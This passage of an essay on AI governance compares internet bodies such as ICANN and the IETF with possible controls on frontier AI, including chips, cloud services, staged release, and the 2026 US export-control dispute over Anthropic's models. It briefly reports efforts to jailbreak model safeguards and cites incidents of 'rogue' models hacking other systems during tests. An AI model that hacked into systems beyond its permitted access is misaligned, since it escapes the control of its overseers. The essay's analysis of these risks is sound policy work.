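A better reply is that the payoffs may be wrong. If a reckless release would bring lawsuits, or a disaster that also ruined the company responsible, releasing alone might earn 2 instead of 4. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then earns 3*p* on average, while releasing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. A laboratory should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

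This trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. Suppose there are six laboratories, and the delay works only if all of them wait. If a laboratory thinks each of its five rivals is 90% likely to wait, and they decide independently, the chance that all five will is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so it should wait too. If it thinks each is 85% likely to wait, the chance falls to about 44%, and it should release.

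A consensus body could make the difference between 85% and 90% by defining the tests and publishing which laboratories have completed them. This would help only if the laboratories already believe that releasing alone is bad for them. If a laboratory still expects to earn 4 by releasing alone, it will take proof that its rivals are waiting as a sign that the market is open.

### Substitutes for the root zone

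ICANN could impose rules that people disliked because those people needed a place in the root zone. "AI has no root", as Chris McElroy puts it in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. In a comment below the article, Mark Datysgeld explained that, as a result, anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) can alter the model and run it without regard to anyone's policy.

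Chips, cloud services and the channels through which models reach users are possible substitutes for a root.

| Point of control | Who controls it | What they can refuse | How a laboratory might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root zone | ICANN | A top-level domain that works worldwide | Hardly any way, since few people use rival roots |
| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers, and governments that restrict exports | New hardware | Smuggle chips, or train more efficiently |
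| Cloud services | A few large companies | Rented computing power | Build data centres, or rent elsewhere |
| Model distribution | App stores, cloud marketplaces and download sites | A listing | Serve customers directly, or publish the weights |

Chips look like the most promising point of control. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are much harder to control than uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken many Nvidia chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware.

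These are good objections to a plan to keep AI from a country permanently. They are weaker against a plan that aims only for delay, because the essay accepts that export controls can gain time. It proposes relying on standards organisations and similar bodies instead, but one of its examples, the US Food and Drug Administration, has much more power than the IETF because it can keep a medicine off the market.

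A cloud company could cut off a laboratory that broke a rule, but it may have reasons not to. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic as well as one of its suppliers of computing power. Other developers, such as Google, own their data centres and don't need to rent.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Datysgeld wrote in February 2026 that existing open models could already do a wide range of legal and illegal tasks on an ordinary gaming computer's graphics card. He thought governments could stop this only by controlling everyone's devices. American law adds another obstacle. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme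 Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

Datysgeld conceded that governments can still influence who operates at large scale by controlling chips and the main platforms. This matters for frontier models because training one takes far more computing power than running an old open model.

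Companies could, in principle, use contracts as a private substitute for the root. A chipmaker would supply only cloud companies that accepted certain safety rules, and those companies would pass the rules on to laboratories, much as ICANN did with domain names. But Network Solutions accepted ICANN's rules only after the Commerce Department pressed it. A chipmaker likewise has little reason to turn away paying customers, so a government would probably have to press it too.

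### Mueller's view of AI as distributed computing

Mueller thinks the search for a point of control starts from a mistake about what AI is. Mueller's *It's just distributed computing* describes AI as many different applications of machine learning, all running on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. To control what AI can do, a government would need to control all four, which Mueller calls "total control of distributed computing". *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) adds that the problems people blame on AI appeared earlier in the history of computing, and that no state has authority over the whole system. Mueller would regulate particular uses instead. For example, banking law would govern a bank's use of a model to decide on loans, without the need for a general regulator of models.

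Mueller, a historian who admires ICANN's independence, conceded in an interview that private multistakeholder institutions did not seem able to assert "hard forms of regulation" over some digital activities (Hendrix, 2025, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*). Mueller did not expect single states or treaties to provide a solution either, and did not know where one would come from.

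The difficulty of defining AI is a weaker argument than it looks. Cihon and colleagues observe that "environment" and "energy" are also hard to define, yet most countries have ministries for them. An AI body could cover only the most dangerous applications, or only very large collections of chips. A more direct counterexample came in June 2026, when the US government named two models and both were offline the same evening. The government did not have to control the world's data, networks or software. Mueller's argument is much stronger for models with published weights. He told Hendrix that DeepSeek, a Chinese open model, was spreading even in countries that didn't want it, because anybody could copy it.

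The amount of control worth having also depends on how dangerous AI is. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller attributes fears of catastrophe to three related fallacies. If he is right, rules for particular uses may be enough, because authorities can deal with each harmful use as it appears. But if one model could help thousands of attackers in the same week, a law against each attack would often come too late.

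### Learning from failures in use

The IETF expects engineers to find a protocol's faults by using it. McElroy asks whether this approach is possible for AI, where running code can cause immediate harm.

Testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 10,000 uses. If testers run it 1,000 times, they have about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failure. They would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the public uses the model a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times on the first day. Public use is an efficient way to discover faults in file transfers, but even one failure is too many if the model helps someone attack a hospital.

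AI laboratories depend partly on trial by deployment, with close monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, outside testers and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before release. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of requests. But Anthropic suspected that no company could achieve perfect resistance, and it expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It therefore kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks and shut them down.

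The best reply is that developers can deploy in stages. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to a small group of partners. If 100 partners each used the imaginary model above 1,000 times, they would see about ten failures in total, and the developer could respond before the public had access. The IETF makes a similar exception for protocols that could disrupt the core of the internet. A consensus body could reasonably define such stages for AI and say what a laboratory must learn from each.

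Staged release helps most when the early failures are mild and the developer can still withdraw the model. It does nothing about weights that are already public, and it comes too late if the harm starts inside the laboratory. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* mentions numerous recent incidents in which "rogue" models hacked other systems. A rule about releases would not cover a model that did this during an internal test.

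### A standard that takes two years

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software.

If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it will double about 6.7 times, or grow roughly 100-fold, in the two years a working group might take to write a standard. A group that began when models could do eight-hour tasks would finish when they could do 800-hour tasks, which is about 20 weeks of full-time work. Two years would be fast by the IETF's recent record.

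The result depends heavily on the rate. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, the increase over two years would be about elevenfold. Task length also doesn't measure danger, and its growth affects some standards much more than others. A form for reporting incidents would still work after a hundredfold increase, but a set of eight-hour test tasks would be nearly useless because every new model would pass. A rule that applied to "any model that can do a day's work" might by then cover cheap models that nobody had meant to restrict.

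Treaties are no faster. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that only networks of separate bodies can respond to the pace of AI. That is a good reason to prefer such bodies to a treaty organisation, but they may still be unable to keep up with AI companies.

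Consensus bodies might do better by separating the parts of a standard that change slowly from those that change quickly. The IETF can publish a protocol once and let others add values to the accompanying lists for decades. An AI standard could similarly specify how to run and report a test, while evaluators replaced the test tasks every few months. The body could also give its thresholds expiry dates, so that outdated ones would lapse unless renewed. But companies would have reason to fight over each renewal, because the threshold would determine who must delay a profitable model.

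A single government can act faster than a treaty body or a working group. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's two best models off the market in one evening. It could move that quickly largely because it acted without a published standard.

### Findings too dangerous for a mailing list

Rough consensus is hard to judge when the evidence for an objection is dangerous to publish. Suppose an evaluator tells a working group that a proposed safeguard is useless because a short prompt defeats it. If the evaluator posts the prompt, criminals can read it. If not, the chair has to judge an objection that only the evaluator can check, and the laboratory that designed the safeguard can dismiss it as vague.

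Cryptography raises the same difficulty for the IETF's own work. In December 2026 the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic security, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. If such a discovery weakened the encryption TLS uses, the IETF would have to help repair the protocol, but the people who knew of the flaw would have good reason not to describe it on an open mailing list until a repair was ready.

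The usual practice in computer security is to tell a small trusted group about a flaw first and the public later. The incident-response teams in FIRST already exchange information among vetted members. This practice delays open debate without preventing it. It works less well for an AI flaw that can't be fixed, because there may never be a safe time to publish.

Governments can keep secrets more easily than consensus bodies, but in 2026 the US government also kept its rules secret. An executive order of 2 June called for a classified process to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In August, the administration had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews, and only a select group of companies knew its details,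 as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

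The argument for keeping methods of attack secret doesn't apply to the threshold for review, the deadline for a decision or the right to appeal. A body that works in public could write those rules, and a smaller group with security clearance could apply them to the dangerous details.

### The export controls of June 2026

The executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence for AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

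The department had not published its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought it had most likely relied on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The authority plausibly covered model weights, which can be exported, but it was much less clear that it covered customers who only send questions to a model on an American server. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law didn't cover it.

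The two sides disagreed about the facts, and outsiders could not tell who was right. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, that the result could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. The company said that the letter gave no details and that it had received only verbal evidence.

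The government soon relented, allowing a partial release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifting the remaining restrictions four days later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. It infers that OpenAI was influenced by what happened to Anthropic, which seems likely, although OpenAI described its decision as part of its continuing work with the government.

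Foreign customers could draw a different lesson, which Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarised as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) feared that customers abroad would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Other governments had similarly worried that the United States could use its control of the root zone to disconnect them. It never disconnected a country that way, but it cut off every foreign user of two AI models less than two weeks after promising not to require licences.

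### The White House accord

The administration took a gentler approach in the autumn. On 29 September six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, accepted a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes the plan as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Gold and Talcott (2026) note in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that it raised questions about enforcement.

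The plan originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are partly meant to stop models from entering other computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

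None of the accord's deadlines had passed by early December, so it is not yet evidence that the companies will keep their promises. Each company also hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants more work has a reason to please its client. Froomkin made the same complaint about ICANN's arbitration providers.

An open body could reduce this problem by specifying what every auditor must examine and report. Otherwise, two companies could both claim to have passed an audit even if one auditor tested the models and the other only read the company's policies.

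### Direct control or a state in the background

The June order shows that a government can require Anthropic to withdraw its models, which no consensus body could have done. The IETF could have published a document advising the withdrawal, but Anthropic could have ignored it. The order doesn't show that the government was right about the danger, or that officials should usually make such decisions alone.

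A government's threat supports a private rule only if breaking the rule makes punishment more likely. The companies know what the government can do to them, but that alone does not make the accord the alternative, a set of private rules with a state behind them, as ICANN's were until 2016. Suppose, as in the case of the two laboratories, that a laboratory gains 1 by breaking a rule, and that it loses 4 if it is punished. If the government punishes half of the laboratories that break the rule and 10% of those that follow it, following the rule reduces a laboratory's average loss from punishment by 1.6, which is more than it would gain by breaking the rule. If the figures are 30% and 20%, following the rule reduces that loss by only 0.4, so the laboratory does better to break it.

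The threat behind the accord looks more like the second case. Nobody has announced a penalty for a company that fails to hire an auditor. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before release and still lost the model. The company was in a separate legal fight with the Defense Department at the time. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A rival could reasonably conclude that avoiding the same treatment depended on staying on good terms with officials, whatever the accord required.

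ICANN's position was more predictable because NTIA announced its conditions at the start of the transition and ICANN's community could publicly debate how to meet them. The companies in the accord have no comparable conditions, and no civil-society groups or independent engineers had to agree to the accord's terms.

The 2026 evidence therefore supports part of each view. Rules that place a heavy burden on companies need a state that can penalize violations. But the state's power is more useful when companies know in advance what will trigger it, and private or open bodies can do much of the work of writing tests and checking results. In October, four companies promised to back a common opt-out from AI training. This doesn't contradict the need for state penalties, because the companies chose a limit they could accept, and the opt-out doesn't cover the use that publishers most wanted to stop.

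Several parties to the June dispute want something like this combination. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that such decisions should rest on third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to supply the standards and the procedure. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, a body like the IETF could write the test methods, independent evaluators could apply them, and a company that refused would face a predictable penalty.

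Such a law would still be national. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that international work on AI includes many companies and civil-society groups, but that states keep the decisive role even in non-binding agreements. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* describes a similar shift on the internet, where governments increasingly act through security policy and criminal law while ICANN and the other multistakeholder institutions formally continue as before. An American statute could stop an American laboratory from releasing a model, but it could not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of a similar one. To prevent that, the United States would need either China's agreement or control over something the Chinese laboratory could not get elsewhere.
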